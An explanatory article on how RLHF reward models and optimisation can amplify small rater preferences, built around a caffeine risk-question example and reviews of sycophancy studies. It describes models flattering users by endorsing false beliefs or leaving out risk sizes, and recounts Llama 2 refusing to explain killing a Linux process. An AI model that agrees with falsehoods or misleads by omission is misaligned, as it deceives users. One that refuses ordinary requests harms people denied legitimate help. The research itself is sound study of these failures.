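# How training on human ratings can make language models favour what users like, including the negative information that risk questions ask for

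## How training on human ratings works, and what is claimed about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers apply it after the model has acquired most of its knowledge of language and the world from a very large body of text. RLHF then shapes tone, format, length and many subtler habits. It did much to turn text predictors into assistants that the public could use. Its main weakness is that an answer can please the person who rates it and still serve that person badly.

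If training rewards whatever users like to read, a model may emphasise risks more than the evidence warrants when asked about risks, and benefits when asked about benefits. Whether this happens, and whether the ratings cause it, depends on several steps between a person's rating and the model's final answer.

### From text prediction to a rated assistant

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of text. The pretrained model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised into September 2026) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet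 gambling law and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other later training, gave two short sentences about Bush and his terms of office, and stopped.

The next step is fine-tuning on example answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good replies, and only its predictions of the replies count toward the training signal. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose three-stage training method became the template for later work. After this stage, the model answers when someone asks it something. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here the actions are possible answers, and the model at this point is the base policy.

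Next, a rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. This choice is recorded as a comparison. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had its early raters use an eight-step scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but training used only which answer they preferred, not how strongly. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, because the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative, and both may be poor.

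Raters often choose between answers by a loose standard. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) criticises the three usual criteria, named in its title, because developers seldom define them precisely. It quotes an influential Anthropic paper that let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Under the original definition, a helpful answer makes a clear attempt at the question posed. A rater who follows that definition has reasonable grounds to mark down an answer about caffeine's dangers that drifts into caffeine's benefits.

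Training generates far more answers than people could read, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard way of fitting it assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, an assumption that goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model:

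P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen; a lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This combines everything that influenced the raters, including accuracy, warmth, length and agreement with their own opinions, into one score. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the assumptions behind this method, including that every preference can be measured and that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. The problem discussed here can arise if the second assumption fails, even if the others hold.

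In the last stage the model writes answers to a fresh run of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is a proxy. Lambert describes the typical curve: the score keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines, with verbose and confident-sounding text among the symptoms. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The quantity that training maximises is

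average score − (1/β) × distance from the base policy

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the same answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) call β the strength of optimisation. A larger β weakens the penalty and strengthens the push toward high scores. (In Lambert's book, β is the weight on the penalty, so a larger β means a weaker push.) Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without any retraining. It draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising N has much the same effect as raising β in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's sense.

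### Other sources of ratings, and current practice

Several variants change where the signal comes from or how it reaches the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one and measuring both shifts against the base policy. It pursues the same objective, so the model can still learn a bias in the comparisons. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. The rater is usually the person who asked the question, which is closest to the situation critics have in mind. Lambert mentions an open question, which he credits to John Schulman, about whether different people should write the prompts and rate the answers in order to avoid flattery. The best-known related episode is OpenAI's GPT-4o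 update of April 2025, which made the model extravagantly agreeable. In AI feedback, another language model does the rating. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the first large documented case, has a model choose between two answers using a written list of principles. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more and that of an AI comparison at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is biased but has little noise.

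Developers' training methods in 2025 and 2026 are only partly public. The makers of the leading closed models have not released full recipes, and according to Lambert, nobody outside knows the balance between human and AI comparisons in the newest systems. In the open recipes, RLHF is one of several training methods. Much of the growth has been in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model largely that way, then added a final round that mixed reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Nvidia has combined human comparisons with AI feedback in its Nemotron line. By 2026, several developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, were training separate specialist models and distilling them into one.

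Human ratings still matter for risk questions, because no program can check whether an account of caffeine's dangers has the right emphasis. For such prompts, developers now also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria specific to each prompt, and a judging model scores answers against them. The judgement still comes from a person or from a model that imitates one, so a lopsided answer from a 2026 assistant could be due as much to an AI judge as to a human rater.

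### Two questions about caffeine

Take a risk question, "What are the dangers of caffeine?", and the matching benefit question, "What are the benefits of caffeine?" Here is an invented one-sided answer to the first:

> Caffeine can cause insomnia, anxiety, a racing heart and raised blood pressure. It is habit-forming, and people who stop suddenly often get headaches and feel exhausted. In large doses it can cause seizures, dangerous heart rhythms and death.

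And a balanced one:

> The most common problem is poor sleep, and some people feel anxious or get headaches when they stop. Most healthy adults can drink a few cups of coffee a day without serious harm, though doctors usually advise pregnant women and people with certain heart conditions to have less. Deaths are rare and mostly involve concentrated powders or tablets.

The one-sided answer contains no false statements, but it doesn't say what dose is harmful, how often harm occurs, or who has reason to worry. A reader could finish it thinking that a morning coffee carries a serious risk of seizure. The balanced answer also discusses only risk. It doesn't list caffeine's benefits, because balancing an answer about risk takes evidence about safety, namely how small the risk is, how certain that is, and who doesn't face it. A one-sided answer to the benefit question would praise caffeine's effects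 on alertness and athletic performance and leave out that it can disrupt sleep.

### The claim in four links

The charge against RLHF strings together four separate propositions:

1. Raters prefer answers that supply the side the question asks for.
2. The reward model learns this preference and gives such answers higher scores.
3. Optimisation against the score strengthens the tendency.
4. On risk questions, the result is more negative content than a sound answer would contain.

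The claim depends on raters leaning toward the one-sided caffeine answer when they see the two side by side, and it is far from obvious that they do. The weaker proposition, that someone who asks about dangers prefers an answer about dangers to one about the coffee trade, is nearly trivial and isn't enough to support the claim. A careful rater may well pick the balanced answer because it reads as better informed. A hurried one may prefer the answer that lists more hazards because it seems more thorough.

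The closest evidence is on sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when accuracy or sound judgement speaks against it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness and found that, other things being equal, raters somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined three sets of human comparisons and found that preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but the effect was weak, differed between datasets, and was often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. If raters' preference for agreement is that inconsistent, it is unsafe to assume that they strongly prefer one-sided risk answers without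 measuring it.

A reward model can go wrong even if the raters judge well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe that training on a dataset full of valid claims may reward validation for good reasons and still teach the model a broader association between agreement and reward. The same problem could arise in the caffeine case if raters rightly prefer answers that name specific dangers to vague ones. A reward model fitted to those choices might learn to favour specific, relevant answers, or it might learn to score answers higher the more dangers they list. Both rules fit the comparisons, and they differ only when an answer lists more dangers than is useful.

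Shapira and colleagues show that optimisation magnifies a trait when answers with that trait are over-represented among the high-scoring ones, a condition that follows from a short formula for the optimised model. They stress that optimisation pressure does not create the bias, which must already be in the learned reward. They also describe the earlier evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational, with the effects of the reward, the training algorithm and their interaction hard to separate. Their theorems about optimisation hold for any measurable trait of an answer, so they apply to one-sidedness as well as agreement, but they cannot show whether raters and reward models favour one-sidedness.

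The fourth proposition, that models are too negative when answering questions about risks, matters most to a worried reader, but it is inferred from the other three. The sycophancy studies measure how models respond to users who hold a view, and a person who asks about the dangers of caffeine may not hold one.

### Answering the question, choosing the emphasis, agreeing with a falsehood

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together three behaviours that produce similar-looking text.

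There is nothing wrong with a model answering "What are the dangers of caffeine?" with a list of dangers, since the question asks for them. A pharmacology student who wants the adverse effects for a revision sheet would be irritated by anything else, and a model that answered every such request with a lecture on balance would be worse. Lambert lists both hedging and flattery as familiar signs of excessive optimisation.

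Selective emphasis is a different kind of fault, because it misleads through true statements. The one-sided caffeine answer lists death beside insomnia without mentioning that insomnia is common and death very rare. The seriousness of the omission depends on what the reader plans to do. It hardly matters to the student, but someone deciding whether to give up coffee needs the missing information more than the rest of the answer. It is seldom clear from the prompt which of these people is asking, which is a good reason to include, by default, a sentence or two on how large and how certain the risks are.

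Sycophancy in the strict sense means endorsing a user's false belief. For example, a user might ask, "Since even one coffee a day wrecks your heart, what else does caffeine do?" A model that accepts the opening clause and goes on to discuss the kidneys has endorsed something untrue. Shapira and colleagues measure how often a model endorses the user's stance across prompts whose implied stance is false. They exclude errors the model would make with no stance in the prompt. Other writers also use the word for undeserved praise of a user's work or uncritical acceptance of a user's framing. Under the broadest of these definitions, almost any compliant answer might qualify.

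A question can imply a stance. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. That wording commits the user to a belief as firmly as a statement would. "What are the dangers of caffeine?" commits the asker at most to the idea that caffeine has some dangers, which is true. The asker might be anxious, curious, drafting a leaflet, or looking for weak arguments to rebut. A model that assumes the asker is worried, and then supports the worry, is tailoring its answer to a stance it has guessed. The formal measure of sycophancy would not count this as sycophancy, since the prompt contains no false belief.

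Selective emphasis can still be sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count omitting relevant concerns as one way a model can endorse a view. On their seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, omission sits just past neutral on the agreeing side. When an asker has already said that caffeine frightens them, the one-sided answer agrees with them by omission. If they haven't expressed that fear, the same answer may still mislead them, but the model has no stated opinion to agree with.

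### Negative about everything, or only on request

A model may dwell on danger for reasons unrelated to the question. Lambert recalls that in 2023, Llama 2's chat models would refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, on the grounds that terminating any process or life form was unethical. He does not blame RLHF alone for this, because deployment instructions and the developer's guidelines for collecting data also contributed. This kind of caution appears across topics, so the model will warn about heart risks even when asked about the benefits of caffeine.

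The claim about ratings concerns a model that turns negative when the question invites negatives and, presumably, positive when the question invites positives. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes sycophancy as a relation between the content of a prompt and the content of the response, which fits this claim too. General gloom can be detected from the responses alone, but detecting gloom that depends on the question requires looking at prompts and responses together. The simplest way is to put both caffeine questions to the same model. The following shares are invented to show what each pattern would look like.

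| Share of sentences about harm | "What are the dangers of caffeine?" | "What are the benefits of caffeine?" |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 70% | 20% |
| After RLHF, negative about everything | 85% | 35% |
| After RLHF, negative on request | 85% | 5% |

The two trained models are indistinguishable on the dangers question but differ on the benefits question. General negativity raises both figures and leaves the gap between them at 50 points, while negativity on request widens it to 80. The base policy also has a gap, as any competent respondent would, because one question is about dangers and the other about benefits. A gap is therefore not evidence of a fault unless someone has also judged how much discussion of harms a sound answer to each question would contain.

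Even if a finished assistant shows an excessive gap, the ratings may not be the cause. Web pages titled "Dangers of caffeine" mostly list dangers, and a model trained only to continue text will tend to do the same, even before any human rating. The example answers used in fine-tuning could also add a slant. Attributing the excess to RLHF requires comparing the same model before and after that stage, on both questions, with everything else in the training held fixed.

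## The mathematics of how a small rater preference grows in training

In an illustrative case, an assistant that has not yet been trained on ratings answers "What are the dangers of caffeine?" one-sidedly 40% of the time and with balance the rest of the time. Raters who see one answer of each kind choose the one-sided answer 60% of the time. Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit of answering one-sidedly. Shapira and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) worked out when this kind of growth happens and how far it goes. They analysed agreement with false beliefs, but their algebra applies unchanged to one-sidedness.

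### From a preference to a gap in score

Run backwards, the Bradley–Terry formula turns a win rate into a difference in score:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

Here P is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. P = 0.6 gives ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. If all one-sided answers share one score and all balanced answers share another, the reward gap between the two types is 0.405.

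The reward model can learn this gap only from comparisons between a one-sided answer and a balanced one, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. When a rater chooses between two lists of dangers, perhaps because one is clearer, the choice affects how those lists score relative to each other, but not whether lists of dangers score above or below balanced answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore average ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs alone. They prove that this average equals the reward gap if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

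In practice the supply is limited, and the base policy determines how many mixed pairs it contains. If 40% of the policy's answers to the caffeine question are one-sided, two random answers form a mixed pair 48% of the time. If only 2% are one-sided, that falls to about 4%, and the developer has to estimate the gap from a small share of the data.

### How optimisation uses the gap

The policy that does best on the training objective, average score minus 1/β times the distance from the base policy, has a simple form:

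new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the formula. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so the marginal return must be the same for every answer. That return is the answer's score minus a penalty that grows with the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become. Setting the returns equal makes the log of the new probability equal to the log of the old one, plus β times the score, plus a constant. Exponentiating gives the formula. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory,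 and remarks that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it. Direct preference optimisation also relies on it.

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability, so an answer that the base policy would never write still has a probability of zero after training, however high its score. This idealised training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

With only two kinds of answer, the odds of a one-sided answer grow by a factor of e^(β × gap), which is 1.5^β in the caffeine case. The odds start at 2 to 3. At β = 1 they become 1 to 1, a share of 50%. At β = 3 the factor is 3.375 and the odds are 2.25 to 1, so the one-sided share is 69%, although the raters are still only 60% in favour.

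Best-of-N works differently because it uses only the rank of each answer. If every one-sided answer scores above every balanced one, best-of-4 returns a balanced answer only when all four draws are balanced. The chance of that is 0.6^4, or 13%, so the one-sided share rises to 87%. The share would be the same even if raters preferred the one-sided answer only 51% of the time, whereas with that preference β = 3 would raise it only to 43%. In real reward models, the scores of one-sided and balanced answers overlap, which makes the increase smaller.

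The table gives the one-sided share after optimisation from three starting points.

| Base share | Raters choosing the one-sided answer | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 69% | 97% | 87% |
| 2% | 60% | 3% | 6% | 54% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 16.5% | 1% | 3% |

A rare habit stays fairly rare under moderate pressure, although its share has tripled by β = 3. At β = 10 it is no longer rare. In the last row, raters prefer balance by 60 to 40, so the same process removes one-sided answers instead of spreading them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without experiments, cites the result to argue that no amount of preference data can rid such training of sycophancy. The formula doesn't support this claim, because the direction of the drift depends on what the raters prefer.

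Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that training generally does not settle at the raters' own 60%, even with a reward model that represents the raters perfectly. The model's share is sure to match the raters' if β is 1 and the base policy is evenly split between the answers. Otherwise a match is a coincidence. In the caffeine example, the one-sided share equals 60% at β = 2 and keeps rising if β does. With no penalty, a 51% preference is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time. An even split is also unrealistic. When the researchers drew two answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, one was usually far more probable than the other, perhaps because the answers differed in length.

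Xiao and colleagues regard any departure from the raters' proportions as a bias. Those proportions would be a poor standard for a question about danger. If six raters in ten like an answer that leaves out how rare the harm is, a good assistant should still include that information.

It is hard to say how large β is in practice. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a penalty weight of 1 as far above the values common in training with verifiable rewards, and gives 0.04 as an example. The penalty weight is 1/β, so 0.04 corresponds to β = 25, at which the one-sided share would pass 99% even from a 2% base. This doesn't predict the share under human ratings, because those scores are on a different scale and a real run may stop well short of the optimum. Still, the values in the table are not extreme. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*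 argues that with a weak penalty, the policy that training aims at is concentrated on few answers, so a narrow range of output need not mean that the optimiser has malfunctioned.

### One habit, opposite content

The same raters now compare answers to "What are the benefits of caffeine?" The one-sided answer now praises caffeine. Raters again choose it 60% of the time, and the base policy again writes one 40% of the time, so every number in the first row of the table stays the same.

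Suppose that 90% of the sentences in a one-sided answer about dangers describe harm, compared with 60% in a balanced one. For answers about benefits, the shares are 5% in a one-sided answer and 25% in a balanced one. Before optimisation, harm fills 72% of the average answer about dangers and 17% of the average answer about benefits. At β = 3, it fills 81% and 11%. The gap between the two questions grows from 55 points to 70, even though no rater in the example has an opinion about caffeine.

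Shapira and colleagues make the corresponding point about agreement. They define the bias as a preference for whatever stance the prompt signals, so it can be positive for prompts on opposite sides of the same issue. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side will therefore not remove it.

### The general condition

Real answers don't come in two kinds with one score each. For any trait and any spread of scores, the paper's first theorem gives the change exactly:

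change in the trait = Cov( trait, e^(β × score) ) / Z

The covariance is taken over answers from the base policy. It is positive when answers with the trait tend to carry more weight than answers without it. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the base share, M₁ is the average weight e^(β × score) among one-sided answers and M₀ is the average among balanced ones. In the caffeine case at β = 1, M₁ is 1.5, M₀ is 1 and Z is 1.2. The change is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.10, which takes the share from 40% to 50%.

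The factor p × (1 − p) explains the second row of the table. It is 0.24 for a base share of 40% and about 0.02 for a base share of 2%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation has little to amplify on factual questions when a model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes. For risk questions, example answers that made one-sidedness rare before RLHF began would offer similar protection, at least under moderate optimisation pressure.

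When β is small, the change is close to β × p × (1 − p) × the average reward gap. At β = 0.1, the caffeine share rises by about one percentage point. The sign of the average gap therefore determines the direction of the change under gentle optimisation, but it may not under stronger optimisation.

### When a majority preference is not enough

Suppose one balanced answer in ten is outstanding. It gives doses, frequencies and the groups at risk in three clear sentences, and raters choose it over a one-sided answer 99% of the time. Against the other nine balanced answers, the one-sided answer still wins with probability 0.6. Overall, one-sided answers win 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 54% of mixed comparisons, so a simple count of votes would suggest that the reward favours them. The average gap is

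0.9 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) = 0.365 − 0.460 = −0.09

The sign has flipped because log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so one loss by a wide margin can outweigh many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority short of unanimity.

The two methods of optimisation can then move the one-sided share in opposite directions. At β = 1, the outstanding answers gain so much weight that the one-sided share falls from 40% to 6%. Best-of-4 raises it to 70%, because four draws include an outstanding answer only 22% of the time, and without one, a one-sided answer outranks the ordinary balanced ones. With best-of-64, the draws almost always include an outstanding answer, and the one-sided share is 2%. Because best-of-N depends on rank, the paper's theorem for it replaces the exponential weight with U^(N−1), where U is the proportion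 of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the answer in question.

Rare high scores can also work against balance. Suppose every balanced answer scores 1. One in twenty one-sided answers, perhaps an especially gripping account of caffeine deaths, scores 5, and the rest score 0. One-sided answers then score 0.75 lower on average. At β = 0.25 their share falls from 40% to 37%, but at β = 1 it rises to 67%. A developer who checked only the average gap, or only a lightly optimised model, would miss the increase.

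Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. The paper gives an example with four answers in which preferences run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The average over mixed pairs favours agreement (0.316), yet the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing answers slightly lower (a gap of −0.066). A further theorem gives conditions that rule out such a reversal. If every win probability lies between 20% and 80%, an average of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap as long as the fitted model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than about 6.5 percentage points on average.

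### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models have such gaps on false beliefs. They used versions of quiz questions with known answers in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply the model has already given. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

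For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones. They instructed the model to support the user's stance and never to admit that it could be wrong for the agreeing answers, and to put factual accuracy first for the correcting ones. Three public reward models then scored the answers. All three were fitted to human comparisons, and they ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

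Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar across the reward models, with no evident improvement in the larger ones, and was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply. On most prompts, correcting the user scored higher, which fits the earlier finding in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that raters like truthful answers as well as agreeable ones.

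The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the average gap and ran best-of-N with a separate model that had not gone through RLHF. As N grew, the rate of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. The gap didn't guarantee this result, because best-of-N depends on ranks and the researchers had measured the gap on another model's answers. They also found more sycophancy in an RLHF-trained version of the separate model than in the version it started from. Both versions already existed, so that comparison doesn't link the increase to the gaps the researchers had measured.

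The main weakness is that differences in style may confound the result. A model instructed to support the user may write more warmly and confidently than one instructed to check the facts, and reward models may score warmth and confidence highly in themselves. The paper acknowledges this but does not control for length or sentiment. Its prompt templates also include one in which the user suggests the correct answer. Agreeing with the user is not an error in that case, so the headline figure would be harder to interpret if it included such prompts.

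### A penalty that cancels the drift

If a reward gap drives the increase, subtracting the right amount from the score should stop it. The paper's correction leaves the score of a correcting answer alone and lowers the score of an agreeing one by

λ = (1/β) × ln( M₁ / M₀ )

or by nothing if that number is negative. In the caffeine example M₁ / M₀ is 1.5^β, so λ is 0.405 for every β. The penalty closes the gap, and the one-sided share returns to 40%. Where scores vary within each kind, λ changes with β. In the example with the gripping accounts of caffeine deaths, it is zero at β = 0.25 and 1.12 at β = 1.

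Many blunter interventions would also bring the share back to 40%, but this one disturbs the rest of the training least. It yields the policy closest to ordinary RLHF in KL divergence among all those no more sycophantic than the base policy. Every one-sided answer loses the same amount, so a clear one still scores higher than a muddled one, and the order among balanced answers doesn't change. Since a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might generalise badly, the paper also derives a single penalty that holds the average steady across a set of prompts.

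The correction restores the base policy's habits, including bad ones, so if 40% was already too high, it remains too high. It also needs a detector that can recognise the unwanted trait during training, which Shapira and colleagues concede is difficult when a model conveys a stance through selective framing. A model trained with the penalty may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues support the correction with a proof, not a training run, though other researchers have tried agreement penalties in practice.

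### People who rate answers to their own questions

The theory takes the raters' preference as given. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may find it kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and choose the answer that matches it.

The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who thinks that muscle turns into fat will tend to ask questions that assume it and then mark down answers that correct it. An independent rater may know that the belief is false. The paper therefore conjectures, but does not test, that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants than independent raters do.

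In principle, researchers could test this easily by collecting ratings of the same answers from the askers and from strangers, fitting a reward model to each set and comparing the gaps. The likely result is less clear for risk questions, because a person who already fears caffeine might reward the frightening answer for confirming the fear or the balanced one for bringing relief. A stranger has neither motive, but also has less reason to care whether the answer is complete.

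### Where the theory stops

The reweighting formula describes a perfect optimiser with a reward model fitted to unlimited data. Actual training only approximates both. Shapira and colleagues note that the resulting errors can interact with overoptimisation, in which the score rises while real quality falls, and may make the drift differ from the prediction. Their formula for best-of-N, however, describes the selection step exactly.

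Some training also changes the objective itself. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent projects, all using task rewards, that improved performance without penalising the model for moving away from its base policy. Without that penalty, the optimum is to always give the highest-scoring answer, and the model's actual behaviour depends on where training stops. Other developers cap the penalty's estimates to keep training stable. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that capping changes the objective and that more samples cannot correct this. The caffeine percentages are therefore best read as a guide to direction and rough scale.

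The theorems apply to risk questions as well as to false beliefs, but the measurements cover only false beliefs, so the 30–40% figure doesn't estimate how often reward models score one-sided risk answers above balanced ones. Risk answers are also harder to label. The claim that muscle turns into fat can be checked against an answer key, but someone has to decide how much an answer about caffeine must mention to count as balanced, and a stricter rule changes both the base share and the gap.

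Agreement with a false belief is also wrong by definition, so a reward gap in its favour is always a fault, but a gap in favour of one-sided risk answers may not be. If most askers were like the pharmacology student with a revision sheet to fill, one-sided answers would suit them, and the formula would still give 69%.

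## What raters and reward models score highly

The results of the caffeine arithmetic depend on an assumption that raters choose the one-sided answer 60% of the time, or 40%. Real preferences have to be measured from data. Researchers have analysed several large collections of comparisons and tested the reward models fitted to them, mostly to study agreement, style and tone. These studies weren't designed around risk questions, but some of their findings are closely relevant to such questions.

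### How much agreement counts

The work began in earnest with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, whose data and models now belong to an earlier generation. The researchers drew 15,000 comparisons at random from the set that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features. Which answer is more truthful? Which is friendlier, or better written? Which agrees better with the beliefs that the user has stated or implied? A label of +1 means that answer A has more of the feature, −1 that B does, and 0 that they are level. A regression then predicted the rater's choice from the labels:

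P(A preferred to B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Here φ stands for the labels and α for the weight of each feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference in score written as a weighted sum of differences that a reader can see. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in comparisons held out from the fitting. A 52-billion-parameter reward model fitted to the same collection predicted about 72%, so the labels seem to capture most of what a reward model could learn from that data.

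Each feature had only a small effect: with everything else equal, having one changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors of the raters' choices. It remained so when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time or hid one of the other features, though in some of these runs an authoritative manner was a better predictor. The labelling question described authoritative answers as confident or forceful ones that might not express nuance adequately, and many lists of dangers fit that description.

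A six-point preference is small, but optimisation can amplify it. If raters chose one-sided caffeine answers 56% of the time and the reward model learned exactly that preference, then by the previous section's formula, the share of one-sided answers would rise from 40% to 58% at β = 3.

The regression can't show whether raters have such a preference, because none of its features records how much danger an answer describes or whether it gives the size of a risk. The closest feature is optimism. The question about implied beliefs might capture something relevant if GPT-4 read a worry into "What are the dangers of caffeine?", but nobody knows how often it did. The weights are also correlations, so raters may have been responding to something that tends to occur with agreement.

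### True answers against agreeable ones

The same researchers also studied cases where agreeing with the user conflicts with the truth. They assembled 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Several exaggerate a danger, such as the claims that too much coffee stunts children's growth, that MSG is harmful even in small doses, and that WiFi radiation can cause cancer. Others understate a danger, such as the claim that strong evidence shows that moderate wine drinking is good for health.

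The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored answers that agreed with a user's misconception higher than bare corrections 95% of the time. It usually scored them lower than corrections that also explained why the user was wrong, but on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most believable, it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

Much of that 95% must be a preference for a worked-out answer over a curt one. The same trap awaits anyone who tests risk questions by setting a full page of hazards against one reassuring sentence. The agreeing answers had a further advantage, because the researchers generated 4,096 of them for each misconception and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. The 45% therefore measures how well a polished falsehood can do, which is a different matter from how often ordinary flattery wins. (Shapira and colleagues, who didn't select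 their agreeing answers this way, found them ahead on roughly 30–40% of prompts.)

People did somewhat better. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair, choosing between an answer that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Because these workers did not hold the beliefs in question, the result shows whether strangers can spot a persuasive error, but not whether believers enjoy having the error confirmed. The researchers broke the results down by difficulty but not by whether the falsehood was alarming or comforting, which may also affect how well it does.

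### Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model

If the reward model sometimes prefers agreement, pushing answers toward high scores ought to produce more of it. The results were mixed. The researchers tracked three kinds of sycophancy:

- feedback: kinder comments on an argument when the user likes it than when the user dislikes it
- answer: changes in accuracy when the user tentatively suggests an answer
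- mimicry: analysing a poem under the wrong poet's name because the user gave that name

One test used best-of-N sampling, which kept whichever of up to 32 answers the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. The answers came from an early version of Claude trained only to be helpful, and this selection reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, however, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. In an older 52-billion-parameter assistant trained against a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend. In theory, best-of-N and reinforcement learning can move a trait in opposite directions. But the starting models and prompts also differed here, so there are several possible explanations for why mimicry sycophancy fell with best-of-N and rose during Claude 2's training.

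The most telling comparison used the same reward model twice. For the second run, the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for accuracy and told the assistant to ignore the user's opinions and mistakes. Selecting answers by the second run's scores gave consistently less sycophantic ones. The reward model could evidently distinguish the better answer from the worse one, but whether it scored the better one higher depended on what the user seemed to want. The claim about risk answers requires this kind of dependence on the question, although in this comparison the user asked for honesty, and honest answers scored higher as a result.

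In a harder test, the researchers instructed a model to agree with misconceptions, sampled 4,096 answers and used the reward model to select one. This reduced sycophancy, but on the hardest misconceptions the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An idealised judge that always preferred a truthful answer would have lowered this to about 25%.

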